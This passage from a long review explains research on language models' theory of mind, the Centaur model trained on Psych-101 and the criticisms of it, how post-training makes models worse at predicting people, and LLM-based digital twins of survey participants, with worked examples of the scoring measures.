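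- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

In one story, a shopper can't see through a can, so the correct answers are that she doesn't know what is inside, that she will pay for it, and that paying is reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks" because they might reveal what is being tested. Three annotators had to approve every story. Guessing would score 50 per cent on each question.

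| | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether the action was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Scores far below 50 per cent can't come from guessing. The models seem to judge Mary by what the reader knows, which is the mistake three-year-olds make about Sally. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. Asked to reason step by step, GPT-4o concluded that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control, though the neighbour could not have known about the snake. The judgement question is less clear-cut, because a model might take "reasonable" to mean that buying mouldy crisps is a good idea. But Gu and colleagues found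 that people answered the three questions more consistently than the models did, so most people do not seem to read it that way.

Reminding a model of its own answer about what the character knows helps a great deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for predicting behaviour rose from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent, and its score for judging it rose from 24.9 to 84.1. GPT-4o reached 82.8 per cent on behaviour but only 42.2 on judgement. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state helped very little. These models could use a belief once reminded of it, but often did not work out for themselves that it mattered. The models that ignored the missing car in the car-wash question had much the same problem.

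Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested how much of this lost performance researchers can recover. With a reminder, the small model Llama-3.1-8B went from 28.9 to 63.2 per cent on predicting behaviour. A few steps of extra training on a similar question with its answer raised the score to 69.7. Showing the model a solved example worked almost as well, at 66.0 per cent, but lowered its score for judging behaviour from 26.2 to 14.0. If the example had taught it to consider what people know, both scores should have risen. On a test in which beliefs change from scene to scene, solved examples raised its accuracy only from 19.7 to 32.6 per cent.

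The exact scores also depend on how researchers collect the answers. Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 41.7 per cent on SimpleToM in the original study and 69.4 per cent in the later one. Gu and colleagues had the model write an answer, while Saxena and colleagues took the option to which it gave the higher probability, which may explain the difference. Both studies found the gap between stating a belief and using it, but a difference of a few points between two models means little.

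### Beliefs inside the network

A network could answer the question about Sally correctly without representing her belief. To check for such a representation, researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a character's belief from the network's internal numbers. Wentao Zhu and colleagues did this in 2024 with openly available models. Their probes could read both what was true in a story and what a character believed. When the researchers shifted the internal numbers in the directions the probes had identified, the models' performance on false-belief questions changed markedly. This second step is essential because a network can contain information that it never uses.

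Nikhil Prakash and colleagues traced the process in more detail in 2025. They gave a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 stories in which two characters each change an object, sometimes without seeing what the other does. The network attached matching internal tags to each character, object and result, and used them to look up the result when answering a question. If the text stated that one character could see the other, the network used another tag to add what that character had seen. To test this explanation, the researchers copied the network's internal numbers from one story into its processing of another and checked whether the answer changed as they predicted.

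*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) proposes that a network uses one internal slot for both the marble's real location and its believed location, and routes one or the other into it depending on the question. On this account, questions about what Anne thinks Sally thinks use the same slot.

This work gives evidence that test scores can't. If changing a representation of Sally's belief changes the answer, the model is not just matching the whole story to one it has read. But the stories are short and very similar, so the representation could be cruder than it looks. A network that recorded only who was in the room when the marble moved would still answer correctly about Sally, but it would fail on stories with transparent boxes. Researchers could check this by repeating the experiments on Ullman's altered stories. They could also look inside a model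 as it predicts what Mary will do, to see whether it fails to represent her ignorance or represents it but doesn't use it.

### Playing against an opponent

In a story, the writer decides what everyone believes and the reader only watches. Games require players to work out what an opponent expects and to act on it. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had 251 people and 2,099 runs of language models play two such games. ("Mentalization" means inferring others' beliefs and intentions to guide one's own choices.)

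In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does better by shirking if the employer doesn't inspect. A simple strategy is to keep a running estimate of how likely an inspection is and correct it after each round, as the Rescorla–Wagner model does with winnings. A more sophisticated player also allows for the employer's reaction, since an employee who has been working hard may attract fewer inspections.

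| | Rounds worked | Rounds on which the player switched | Average payoff (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34% | 46% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 53% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 4% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1, asked to predict the employer | 47% | 70% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 0.4% | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek, asked to predict the employer | 40% | 39% | 0.50 |

The more sophisticated rule gave the best account of both people's and GPT-5's choices. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked almost every time, even though the employer adapted to them. They shirked less often once the researchers had them predict the employer's next move. Better predictions do not explain all of the improvement, because DeepSeek and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash both earned more even though DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse than chance. Players who switched more often tended to earn more, so becoming less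 predictable may have helped.

The other game was a version of rock-paper-scissors against programs of varying complexity. The simplest did not try to anticipate the player, and the most complex took into account what the player expected it to do. GPT-5 scored higher than people against every program. People did slightly worse as the programs became more complex, while GPT-5 did better.

GPT-5 had some advantages in this comparison, since it could reason before choosing and had the history of play in its prompt, while people had three seconds to choose. More importantly, the opponents in both games were programs, although the researchers had told the human players that they were facing a real person. GPT-5 could therefore succeed by working out an algorithm, which requires no knowledge of how people get bored, bluff or hold a grudge. The results are good evidence that GPT-5 can use a model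 of an opponent to choose its own actions, which many earlier models could not do unprompted, but they are weaker evidence of how well it understands people.

Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments and Anthropic's AI-run shop involved real people, but neither measured how well the AI tracked what those people believed.

### What a fair test would need

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) examined 58 papers on machine theory of mind and found that most of the work used false-belief tests. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend the approach that researchers take with animals, which is to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, one by one and build a case from several kinds of evidence.

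Some of the necessary controls are now common. Kosinski used matched stories to detect models that answer as if everyone is mistaken, and De Haan and colleagues used stories the models could not have memorised. Any published item can end up in later training data, so researchers have to keep writing new ones. Fewer studies give people the same items under comparable conditions. Without results from the 757 people who took Ullman's altered stories, the models' failures on them would have looked like a fault found only in machines.

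Researchers also have to decide what to measure. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement over whether these models have theory of mind to uncertainty about whether they should match people's behaviour or the processes behind it. A company choosing a customer-service agent may need only the behaviour, and SimpleToM suits that purpose better than a direct question about Sally. A psychologist who wants a mechanistic model also needs evidence from inside the network and a comparison with how people reach the same answers.

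The largest gap in these tests is that they don't cover real people's beliefs. The writer of each story above decided what the character thinks, and the game opponents followed known rules. A better experiment would give several people different information, have them work on a shared task, and ask each of them privately, every few minutes, what they believed and planned to do. A model and a group of human observers would follow the same conversation and predict those answers and the participants' next actions. Nobody would remind the model or the observers that a participant had missed an important message.

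## Predicting people's choices in psychology experiments

In tests like SimpleToM, a model predicts what an invented person will do. Psychologists have detailed records of what real people did in laboratory tasks, often hundreds of choices by one person, and researchers can test a model by having it predict each choice from the earlier ones. The best-known model built to predict such choices is Centaur, which its developers presented as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. They trained it on what was then the largest dataset of its kind, so it is a useful test of the idea that enough data will produce a working model of human psychology.

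### Building Centaur

For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues first rewrote the records of 160 psychology experiments as plain text. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what the participant saw, each choice and its result. One transcript describes two slot machines, B and C, and then records that the participant pressed C and lost 8 points, pressed B and got nothing, and so on. The collection, called Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in games of chance, memory tests, category learning and other tasks.

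The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta with 70 billion internal numbers. They left those numbers unchanged and added small tables of new ones beside them. Where the original network multiplies an input X by a table W, the adapted network computes:

Y = XW + αXL<sub>1</sub>L<sub>2</sub>

Here L<sub>1</sub> and L<sub>2</sub> are the new tables and α sets how much they count. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it holds 64 million numbers. An L<sub>1</sub> with 8 columns and an L<sub>2</sub> with 8 rows together hold only 128,000. All the added numbers came to 0.15 per cent of the original model's size, and training them took about five days on a single chip. The training penalty applied only to the participants' choices, so Centaur learned to predict those choices rather than the wording of the experimenters' instructions.

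### Scoring a forecast

Binz and colleagues scored the models with the same penalty that developers use to train language models, averaged over all the choices. Statisticians call it the negative log-likelihood, or NLL:

NLL = −(1/T) Σ ln p<sub>t</sub>

T is the number of choices, and p<sub>t</sub> is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made on turn t. Lower scores are better.

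Suppose Maria chooses between two slot machines three times, and a model gives her actual choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The penalties are 0.22, 0.51 and 1.20, which average 0.65. A model that always gave each machine 50 per cent would score 0.69. The first model is only slightly better than guessing, even though it gave the machine she chose the higher probability two times out of three. Confident mistakes carry much larger penalties. If the first model had given Maria's third choice a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.3, its average would have been 1.24, far worse than guessing.

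A score corresponds to a probability of e<sup>−NLL</sup>. A model would score 0.65 if it gave every choice people actually made a probability of about 52 per cent.

### New participants and new experiments

In the first test, the researchers trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and had it predict the choices of the rest. It scored 0.44 (a probability of about 64 per cent), compared with 0.58 (about 56 per cent) for the original Llama and 0.56 (about 57 per cent) for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. These specialised models included prospect theory, a leading account of how people choose between gambles, and several models of learning from reward. Centaur beat them in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had such a model.

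Namazova and colleagues point out that this comparison put the specialised models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each participant separately, to allow for differences such as how fast people learn. Here each model used a single set of values for all participants, while Centaur could pick up a participant's habits from the earlier part of the transcript.

Predicting new people's choices in a familiar experiment is the easiest case, so Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that differed from its training data in three ways.

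| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story around the task | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The whole subject (logic) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur had seen the "two-step task" in training with a story about spaceships, and it also predicted people's choices well when the story was about magic carpets. In the usual spaceship version, the player chooses one of two ships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other one. The player then asks one of two aliens on the planet for treasure, and the aliens' generosity slowly changes. A player who finds treasure after an unusual flight can take the same ship again because it led to treasure, or switch to the other ship because that one usually goes to the planet with the treasure.

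The test with a new number of options used three. Centaur had trained on games with two options and games with more than three, so the change was modest. The specialised model scored close to random guessing (ln 3 ≈ 1.10), probably because the researchers had fitted it to a two-option game. The logic questions came from a law-school admission test. Psych-101 included problems about probability and causes but none about logic, so Centaur's improvement over Llama is evidence that some of its training carried over to another subject.

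Binz and colleagues added six experiments from outside the training data, on topics such as moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur reliably beat Llama in five. In the sixth, which required long sequences of decisions, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### Response times and brain activity

People usually take longer to respond when they are less sure what to choose. Binz and colleagues predicted nearly four million response times from how evenly Centaur spread its probabilities across the options. These predictions explained 87 per cent of the variation, compared with 75 per cent using Llama and 77 per cent using the specialised models. The percentages include variation from baseline differences, such as some people being slower than others, so the gaps between the models are more informative than the percentages.

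The researchers also compared Centaur with brain scans of 94 people playing the two-step game. They fitted a formula to two blocks of scans to predict each brain region's activity from the network's internal numbers, then tested it on a third block. Centaur's numbers gave better predictions than Llama's throughout the network, even though Centaur's training included no brain data. The predictions were best in the part of the brain that controls the right hand, which participants used to press the buttons, so much of the match may reflect Centaur's success at predicting which button they would press. In a second dataset, from five people reading short sentences, Centaur's advantage was barely detectable.

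Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, question whether we can learn much about the mind from such a match. Using the same scans from the two-step game, they obtained high correlations from general-purpose language models by a different method, without fine-tuning the models or reading their internal numbers. They also gave such models information about the game's reward structure and found that some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur. This result is hard to compare with Centaur's because they had to estimate the models' probabilities by asking the models for each of 300 decisions 150 times, and they call the comparison descriptive only. But if quite different systems can produce similar correlations, the correlations are weak evidence that Centaur works as people do.

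### Earlier choices as a shortcut

When Centaur predicts a participant's fiftieth choice, its input includes the first forty-nine. Some people alternate between two keys, and others press the same one for long stretches. A model could predict choices from these habits without using any information about the task.

Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025), tested this by removing either the task description or people's earlier choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models in some tasks when it had the earlier choices but no description, and did worse than those models in other tasks when it lacked the earlier choices. They concluded that much of its advantage comes from patterns in people's sequences of choices.

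Results from Binz and colleagues partly support this. For two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between money now and more money later, they could estimate a noise ceiling, the best score a model could get given how randomly people answer. Centaur beat the estimated ceiling when it was given the whole transcript, which is possible because the estimate ignores any link between one choice and the next. Given each choice separately, it only matched the specialised models, at roughly half of the ceiling. Its advantage over existing theories in these two experiments therefore came from having the participants' earlier choices as input.

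Predicting people's choices from their earlier ones is legitimate. If Maria has refused every gamble so far, anyone would expect her to refuse the next. But if Centaur uses little else, it will fail in new experiments, where the task has changed and nobody has made any choices yet.

### An instruction to press J

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the instructions on the four tasks where Centaur fitted people best. In one of these, the participant learns which trees grow well in which garden by accepting or rejecting each tree. Liu and Ding tried three changes:

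- deleting the instructions but keeping the rest of the transcript;
- deleting everything except the participant's choices;
- replacing the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text contained.

If Centaur had followed the instructions in the third condition, it would have predicted J every time and fitted the real participants' choices badly. Instead, it predicted their choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, as it did when the instructions were missing. Given only the earlier choices, it beat the specialised models on two tasks. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

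Liu and Ding's conclusion about the false order to answer J is too strong. The rest of the transcript showed a participant who kept pressing other keys, apparently defying the order. A sensible human forecaster would expect that person to keep ignoring it. Centaur's training also rewarded it for predicting what the participant did, whatever the instructions were. A better test would give Centaur the order with no human choices after it, let it answer by itself and count how often it answers J. Liu and Ding also found that every change made Centaur's predictions worse, so it was making some use of what they had removed.

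### Removing the task piece by piece

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, examined the shortcut more thoroughly. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and removed different parts of the transcripts in 27 experiments, using eight of the models. The most informative change kept the layout of every turn but replaced its content with vague phrases, so that a player who had won 12 points now won "some points". They measured how much of a model's success survived by its retention:

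R = (ln k − NLL after the change) / (ln k − original NLL)

Here k is the number of options, so ln k is the score for guessing. If a model scores 0.44 on a two-option task and 0.48 after the change, its retention is (0.69 − 0.48) / (0.69 − 0.44), or about 0.84. Average retention was also 0.84 when Oh and Gobet removed the instructions, but −0.12 when they made the content vague and −0.26 when they left only the earlier choices.

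So these models depended heavily on what participants saw and on the results of their choices. But the measure may exaggerate how much information this content supplies. A model that lacked the information could still score zero by guessing. A negative score means the model made confident wrong predictions, perhaps because the altered transcripts looked unlike anything in its training.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier turns. This hardly changed the models' predictions in an experiment where people picked the odd one out from three objects and each set was unrelated to the others. In another experiment, each offer of money depended on the participant's previous answer, so shuffling should have changed the predictions, and it did.

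These results count against the strongest version of the criticism, that Psych-101 teaches a model only to continue a pattern of key presses. They also explain the critics' findings. Removing the instructions makes little difference, as Liu and Ding reported, because the rest of the transcript usually reveals the task. Xie and Zhu found that choices alone were enough on two tasks, but those tasks were not typical of the 27. Oh and Gobet tested their own models rather than Centaur, but the result probably applies to Centaur too, because their models had the same training data and behaved much like it on familiar tasks.

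### Running Centaur on its own

To test whether Centaur can simulate people and not only predict them, Namazova and colleagues had it continue from its own earlier choices in three tasks.

The first was the slot-machine game from the opening section, in which the odds swap halfway through. Centaur predicted the choices in the test data better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it switched machines less clearly. In some runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama behaved more like the players in the data. The researchers had simulated those players with the Rescorla–Wagner model, so this task shows that Centaur failed to learn from reward but is only indirect evidence that it differs from people.

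The second task, the "horizon task", used data from 31 people. Players choose freely between two slot machines, either once or six times. People with six choices more often start with the machine they know less about, since they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model, but when it played by itself, having six choices did not make it more likely to try the less familiar machine.

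The third was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. Players match cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies, and the rule changes from time to time. People sometimes stick with the old rule too long or abandon the right one. Centaur made far more of both mistakes than people did, and a specialised model also predicted people's choices better than Centaur.

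Binz and colleagues had reported better results. When they ran Centaur alone on the horizon task, it won an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as people did. In the two-step task, its strategy varied between runs, as it does between people. In some runs it repeated choices that had been rewarded, and in others it planned ahead. In a third study, people had been better at predicting other people's strategies than an artificial player's. Centaur was too, predicting 64 per cent correctly for people and 35 per cent for the artificial player.

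The two accounts of the horizon task may both be right. Psychologists designed the task to measure how much more people explore when more choices remain, but a player can explore the right amount on average without showing this increase. The test of equal winnings was also lenient. It allowed a difference of up to 3 points, about one standard deviation of people's own winnings (2.9 points).

One likely cause of Centaur's trouble is its training, in which every earlier choice came from a real person. When it plays by itself, an odd first choice becomes part of the input for the second, and the transcript can soon look unlike any it was trained on. This may also help explain why Centaur did so badly in the potion game.

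### Memory without human limits

Critics also say that Centaur lacks limits that people have. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers, a psychologist there, and his colleagues tested Centaur and found its short-term memory and reaction times considerably different from people's. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that the model behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment or when given absurd instructions.

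The finding about reaction times doesn't necessarily conflict with the good predictions above, because Binz and colleagues calculated those times from the spread of Centaur's probabilities instead of having Centaur produce them.

Centaur's memory differs from people's because of how the network works. People can keep about three or four items in mind, and these fade or get mixed up. Centaur's attention mechanism can draw on any part of a transcript tens of thousands of tokens long. As Da Pelo and colleagues note, nothing in it corresponds to the human limit or to forgetting. Psych-101 includes memory tests, so Centaur could learn where people tend to make mistakes in them. But it would have to learn those mistakes as facts about particular tasks, and it might not make them in a task with a different layout.

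A researcher who only wants forecasts for standard memory tests can ignore this. But Binz and colleagues also suggest using Centaur to try out new experiments before recruiting participants, and a model that remembers everything could make an experiment that is impossibly hard for people look easy.

### Using a forecast to improve a theory

Regardless of how Centaur works internally, it can also help psychologists find errors in simpler theories. Binz and colleagues showed this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, who were right 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of the time.

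The researchers first asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to explain the choices. It proposed that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the best expert's rating only to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but the formula didn't. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it.

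The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average:

weight of each expert = σ × (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) + (1 − σ) × (1, 1, 1, 1)

Suppose the first and last experts like product A, and all but the first like product B. Counting ratings favours B by 3 to 2, while weighting the experts by quality favours A by 1.125 to 0.875. The combined formula chooses A when σ is above 0.8 and B when it is lower. On a measure that penalises poor fit and extra parameters, where lower is better, the first formula scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the revised formula 71.7. The revised formula fits on one line, yet it did as well as Centaur, a network with 70 billion parameters, and a psychologist can read it as a claim about how people choose. These scores don't show whether the formula describes what goes on in people's heads.

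### Helpful assistants make worse participants

Researchers who want simulated participants often use chatbots, which are post-trained language models. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) examines how post-training affects a model's predictions of people. It compares base models from three openly available families (Qwen, Llama and Olmo) with their post-trained versions. For this comparison, the researchers assembled Psych-201, which contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. This dataset is larger than Psych-101 and includes more children and more people from different countries.

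The base model predicted people's choices better in almost every comparison. Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the individual scores, averaged 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These effects are small but were in the same direction across model families and sizes.

Overconfidence could explain part of such a result, but not all of it. Suppose 70 per cent of people take a sure £40 rather than a gamble. A base model that gives the sure sum a probability of 0.7 will have an NLL of 0.61. A post-trained model that gives it 0.95 will have an NLL of 0.93, although both models give the higher probability to the option that most people choose. Overconfidence alone would not change how often models pick people's most common choice. Post-trained models picked it less often than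 base models did, so post-training must also have changed which answers they rated most likely.

The largest losses were in tasks about language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models are good at language tasks because they are models of human language, and that post-training replaces people's rules of thumb with correct answers. This would fit chatbots' tendency to predict that people will choose between gambles more rationally than they do.

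The gap between base and instruction-trained models is growing, at least in the Qwen family, where the researchers compared several generations. It was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models also got better at predicting people over the same period. The study does not cover the closed models behind ChatGPT or Claude, whose developers use their own post-training methods.

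Further training can make a model more or less human-like, depending on what the training rewards. Training for helpful or correct answers made models slightly worse at predicting people. Centaur was trained on people's actual choices, and its predictions improved by d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10) on Psych-201 tasks that were not in its training data.

### What more data has improved

The gains from adding more participants are shrinking. Oh and Gobet trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a sixteenth of Psych-101, then doubled the data four times. The model's negative log-likelihood (NLL), a measure of prediction error, fell by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. Model size also made little difference on familiar experiments. A 0.6-billion-parameter model matched their reproduction of Centaur when it was given enough added trainable parameters.

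Larger models did clearly better on eighteen experiments outside the training data, where the eight main models' scores ranged from 0.79 to 1.03, compared with 0.51 to 0.54 on familiar experiments. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best base model with no training on Psych-101. A better base model may therefore help more with a new experiment than training on other experiments does. Oh and Gobet kept all 160 experiments in every version of the training data, so their results don't show how much a wider range of experiments would help.

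*CogGym* (2026) tested 50 language models on 258 experiments about common-sense reasoning from 100 papers. Larger and newer models matched people's judgements better, but progress was slower than on mathematics and programming. On written tasks, the best model accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in people's judgements. For comparison, split-half reliability, which measures how well one half of the participants predicts the other, was 93 per cent. On video tasks, the best model reached 43 per cent, and split-half reliability was 92 per cent.

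This improvement can occur even as post-training makes predictions worse by a growing amount, because base models are getting better and post-training takes away only part of the gain. Training a model to be right also harms its predictions less in common-sense tasks, where people often give the sensible answer, than in tasks where people typically make mistakes.

More data has not made simulated behaviour reliable. In the slot-machine game, models fine-tuned on millions of human choices predicted people's choices better but played less like people. Psych-101 also leaves out experiments that are hard to put into words, and most of its participants come from rich Western countries. Psych-201 covers a wider range of people, but Oh and Gobet point out that neither dataset follows the same person from one experiment to another. A model can therefore learn how people in general gamble or remember,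 but not whether cautious gamblers also learn or remember in a particular way. Giving the models in the Psych-201 study facts about each participant, such as age and education, hardly improved their predictions.

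## Simulating a particular person

In the Psych-201 study, Binz and colleagues began each transcript with a short interview in which the participant stated their age, gender, education and, where available, details such as a clinical diagnosis. Depending on the model, this changed the predictions by between d = −0.02 and d = 0.02, which is practically nothing. The effect was just as small in developmental experiments, where people of different ages behave differently.

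One likely reason is that the models could already see the participant's earlier choices. Personal information should matter more when a model has to predict someone's answer to a question unlike any they have answered before. Researchers try to make such predictions with digital twins.

### How researchers build a twin

Most digital twins are ordinary chatbot models with a long prompt. To make a twin of Maria, a researcher gives the model Maria's statements about herself and instructs it to answer new questions as she would. A twin of someone else can use the same model with a different prompt.

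The simplest digital twins use only demographic facts such as age, region and political party. Peng, Gui and colleagues built fuller ones in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025, published in *Science Advances* in 2026) by giving OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions. More than half of the questions were about personality. Others tested cognitive abilities, measured attitudes to risk and money, or repeated well-known experiments on biases. People took nearly two and a half hours to answer the full set.

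Park and colleagues combined surveys with an interview. A program with a synthetic voice asked people to tell the story of their lives, then asked about their views on social issues, choosing follow-up questions as it went. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Each participant received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments.

Researchers can also fine-tune a model on other people's answers to the questions it will predict. The model might learn how churchgoing nurses tend to answer a question about divorce, then predict the answer of a churchgoing nurse who was not in the training data. This usually improves the predictions, but researchers first need a large sample of people's answers to the same question.

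For a fair test, the prompt must not contain the answers the twin has to predict. Park and colleagues compared every survey question with every interview question, 54,694 pairs in all, and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

### Accuracy and telling people apart

Peng and colleagues scored each answer by how close it came to the person's own:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range

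The range is the highest possible answer minus the lowest. On a scale from 1 to 7, the range is 6, so if Maria answered 5 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

A forecast can score well without considering who is answering. For example, a model might make the same forecast for three people who each rate their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7.

| | "I enjoy family meals" | "I trust my neighbours" | "I would like a pet snake" |
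|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Tom | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Ann | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Forecast for everyone | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The forecast is off by two thirds of a point on average, so its accuracy is 0.89. But it doesn't distinguish Maria from Tom on any question. To measure how well forecasts distinguish people, researchers correlate them with the answers across people, one question at a time. A correlation of 1 means forecasts and answers rise exactly in step, and 0 means they are unrelated. When everyone gets the same forecast, Peng and colleagues count the correlation as 0.

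Correlating across questions for one person gives a very different result. Maria's three answers correlate with the forecast at 0.98, Tom's at 0.96 and Ann's at 1.00, because all three people like family meals more than snakes. A company that wants to know which customers will accept an offer needs a high correlation across people, which these figures don't measure.

Forecasts can also get better at telling people apart without getting closer to their answers. In an example from Peng and colleagues, one person rates their feeling of lacking control at 2 and another at 4. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins with fuller information might answer 3 and 5. All four forecasts are one point off, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. On a real outcome of this kind, fuller information raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy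 rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

### Nineteen studies with new questions

Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies on subjects such as misinformation, hiring algorithms, luxury goods and privacy. A total of 1,784 people who had answered the 500 questions took part. The researchers gave the same study questions to these people's twins and compared the two sets of answers on 164 outcomes.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
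|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1 with over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The model's accuracy of 0.748 was only slightly higher than the 0.734 it scored with no information about the person, and random answers scored 0.629. The difference in accuracy between giving the model 14 demographic facts and giving it the full set of answers was small enough to be due to chance.

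The full answers did more for the correlation, but 0.20 is still weak, comparable to the correlation between people's height and their intelligence. If answers followed a bell curve, twins with this correlation would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. (The model without personal information scored slightly above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

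The twins were not much better as a group. On average, their mean answer to a question differed from the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations. The mean of eight randomly chosen people would typically be about as far off (1/√8 ≈ 0.35).

### Survey questions and games for money

Park and colleagues had more success predicting their participants' answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS). They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the person's answer exactly.

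| Source of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 35% |
| The sample's commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographics | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned with demographics | 62.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B with interview and surveys | 69.0% |
| Decision trees with demographics and other survey answers | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with interview and surveys | 72.8% |
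| Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned with interview and surveys | 75.2% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

With only demographic facts, Claude was barely more accurate than predicting the most common answer for everyone. Adding the interview and surveys raised its accuracy by 12.4 percentage points. Fine-tuning helped Qwen, a much smaller, openly available model, but only when Qwen also had the interview and survey data. Most of the interview added little accuracy, though. Claude scored 67.1 per cent with a random fifth of the transcript and no survey answers, compared with 69.4 per cent with the whole interview.

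The decision trees are a much older and simpler method, which makes them an important comparison. A tree sorts people by one question after another, such as whether they go to church every week and then whether they are married, and predicts an answer for each resulting group. The researchers used a version that adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It nearly matched Claude without any interview. But the trees had to learn from other participants' answers to the question they were predicting. Claude did not, so a twin like Claude's can attempt a question that nobody has answered yet.

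Fuller information did not help twins predict how people played games for money, such as the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to give to someone else. Across five games, on a scale from 0 to 1, twins built from demographics were off by 0.27 on average, and twins built from interviews and surveys by 0.29. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21.

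Fine-tuned Qwen had a smaller error, 0.24, but it achieved this by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

Park and two of his colleagues co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, and another colleague holds shares in it. The researchers designed the study and collected the data before Simile was founded, but revised the study afterwards.

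### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues identified five ways their twins misrepresented people. Park and colleagues looked for the same problems in their own twins and found that better information reduced several of them.

The twins were too similar to one another, which Peng and colleagues call insufficient individuation. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, their answers varied less than people's did. The twins' answers were also closer to those GPT-4.1 gave without any personal information (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they simulated (0.252). This second comparison is somewhat biased against the twins, because even a perfect twin could not match the random errors in people's answers.

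Park and colleagues ran a similar comparison on GSS questions for 200 participants. Twins built from demographics agreed with a generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and with the real person 61 per cent of the time. Twins built from interviews and surveys agreed with the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time and with the real person 73 per cent of the time. The spread of answers was 70 per cent of the participants' own for the demographic twins and 87 per cent for the twins built from interviews and surveys.

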